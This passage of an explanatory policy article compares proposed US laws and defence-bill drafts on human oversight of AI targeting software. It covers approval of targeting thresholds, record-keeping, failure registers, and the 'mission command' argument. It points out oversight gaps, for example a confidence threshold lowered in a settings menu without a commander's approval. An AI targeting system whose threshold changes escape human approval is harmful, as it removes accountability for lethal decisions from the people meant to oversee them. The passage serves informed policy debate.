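Schiff's bill comes closest to addressing category-level pre-approval, because a "class of engagements" could be all the launchers in the invented order. Someone would have to answer for the class as well as for each strike. But the bill's scope is uncertain. The *HALO Act* (2026) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". Those verbs describe Maven well, but a lawyer could argue that software with no weapon attached is not a weapon system.

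Kelly's bill has a narrower scope. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words as the directive, and its official title mentions only such weapons. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while providing continuous human oversight. Those aims will conflict whenever the number of nominations grows faster than the number of reviewers.

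The Senate Armed Services Committee based its draft of the 2027 defence bill mainly on the Coons and Reed text and added much of Kelly's. The draft would require commanders and operators to be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force, and to understand the weapon's operational context. It also calls for training in how to question and override the software. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would help an inspector work out why the van scored 84.

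The draft would also create a register of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the software finds the right man and the bomb also kills 12 of his relatives, within an allowance of 20 civilian deaths, the system has not failed and the register might have no entry. The Pentagon's operational testing office would run tests in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

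The House Armed Services Committee's draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, is less detailed but covers earlier steps in the process. It would give the Pentagon a year to extend its policy to software used for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", which includes the system that nominated the van. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said that in ordinary planning, people with different expertise check one another, while an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow.

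The House draft, however, leaves most of the content to the Pentagon. It asks for "appropriate" requirements on approval and record-keeping. It also asks for procedures to field a system rapidly after changes to its software, models or data, but does not require a commander to approve who newly qualifies as a target. Lowering a threshold might not count as a software change, since an operator may be able to do it in a settings menu. The Pentagon could also keep using its existing systems while it wrote the new policy. Basumallik and colleagues report that a later version added procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

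Just Security's comparison mentions no limit on casualty allowances in any of these measures, and finds that none addresses the pace and scale of AI-assisted campaigns. The Senate measures mostly concern the final approval and the ability to stop a weapon. The House draft covers how targets are made, but only by requiring the Pentagon to write rules about it.

The House Armed Services Committee released the final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, on 8 December 2026. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, puts it at 4,110 pages and reports that the House and Senate still seemed to disagree on how to proceed, because the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation. The final text may have changed or dropped any of the draft provisions. A legislator comparing the versions should start with Titles XV and XVI, where the drafts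 put their AI rules, and check who must approve software changes and whether the definitions still include target development.

### The case for the existing rules

Binding rules support the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop. The law of war applies to a strike whatever software helped to plan it, and rules of engagement bind the officer who signs. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that its drafters had meant it to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about a revision because he expected the military to want reliable weapons. Still, he thought it could be useful for Congress to write the human's central role into law.

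Technology also changes faster than laws. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy could be out of date within six months. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, thought targeting software "begs for legislative oversight" but worried that lawmakers would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved. These are good reasons to keep an 80 or 90 per cent threshold out of the law, but weaker reasons to leave it unclear who must approve the threshold, because a rule requiring a commander's approval would still work after the software changed.

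Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues make a more ambitious argument, based on how armies already delegate. Their chapter, *Meaningful Human Command*, shares its title with Devitt's paper on advance instructions. They object that "meaningful human control", the usual phrase in debates on autonomous weapons, assumes fairly simple machines and a person who manages them closely. They argue that people should command machines instead as the machines become more capable. Their model is mission command, in which a leader explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and trusts subordinates to choose how to achieve it.

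On this view, a category order may be a respectable way to exercise judgement. But issuing the order is only part of mission command, which the chapter divides into four functions: establishing intent, assigning roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring how things develop. The loose order partly assigns roles and sets constraints, but it doesn't explain why the commander wants the launchers destroyed, and nobody has to check what the strikes are hitting.

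Mission command also depends on trust in a subordinate's competence and initiative. The chapter's answer to whether machines can meet several of mission command's principles is "Yes and No", depending on the context. Suppose the commander wants to stop rocket fire on a town, and at midnight the militia agrees to hand over its launchers at a crossroads. A captain who knew the purpose would hold fire when the trucks began to move, but the software would detect 14 launchers on the road, all with excellent scores, and nominate every one as a target.
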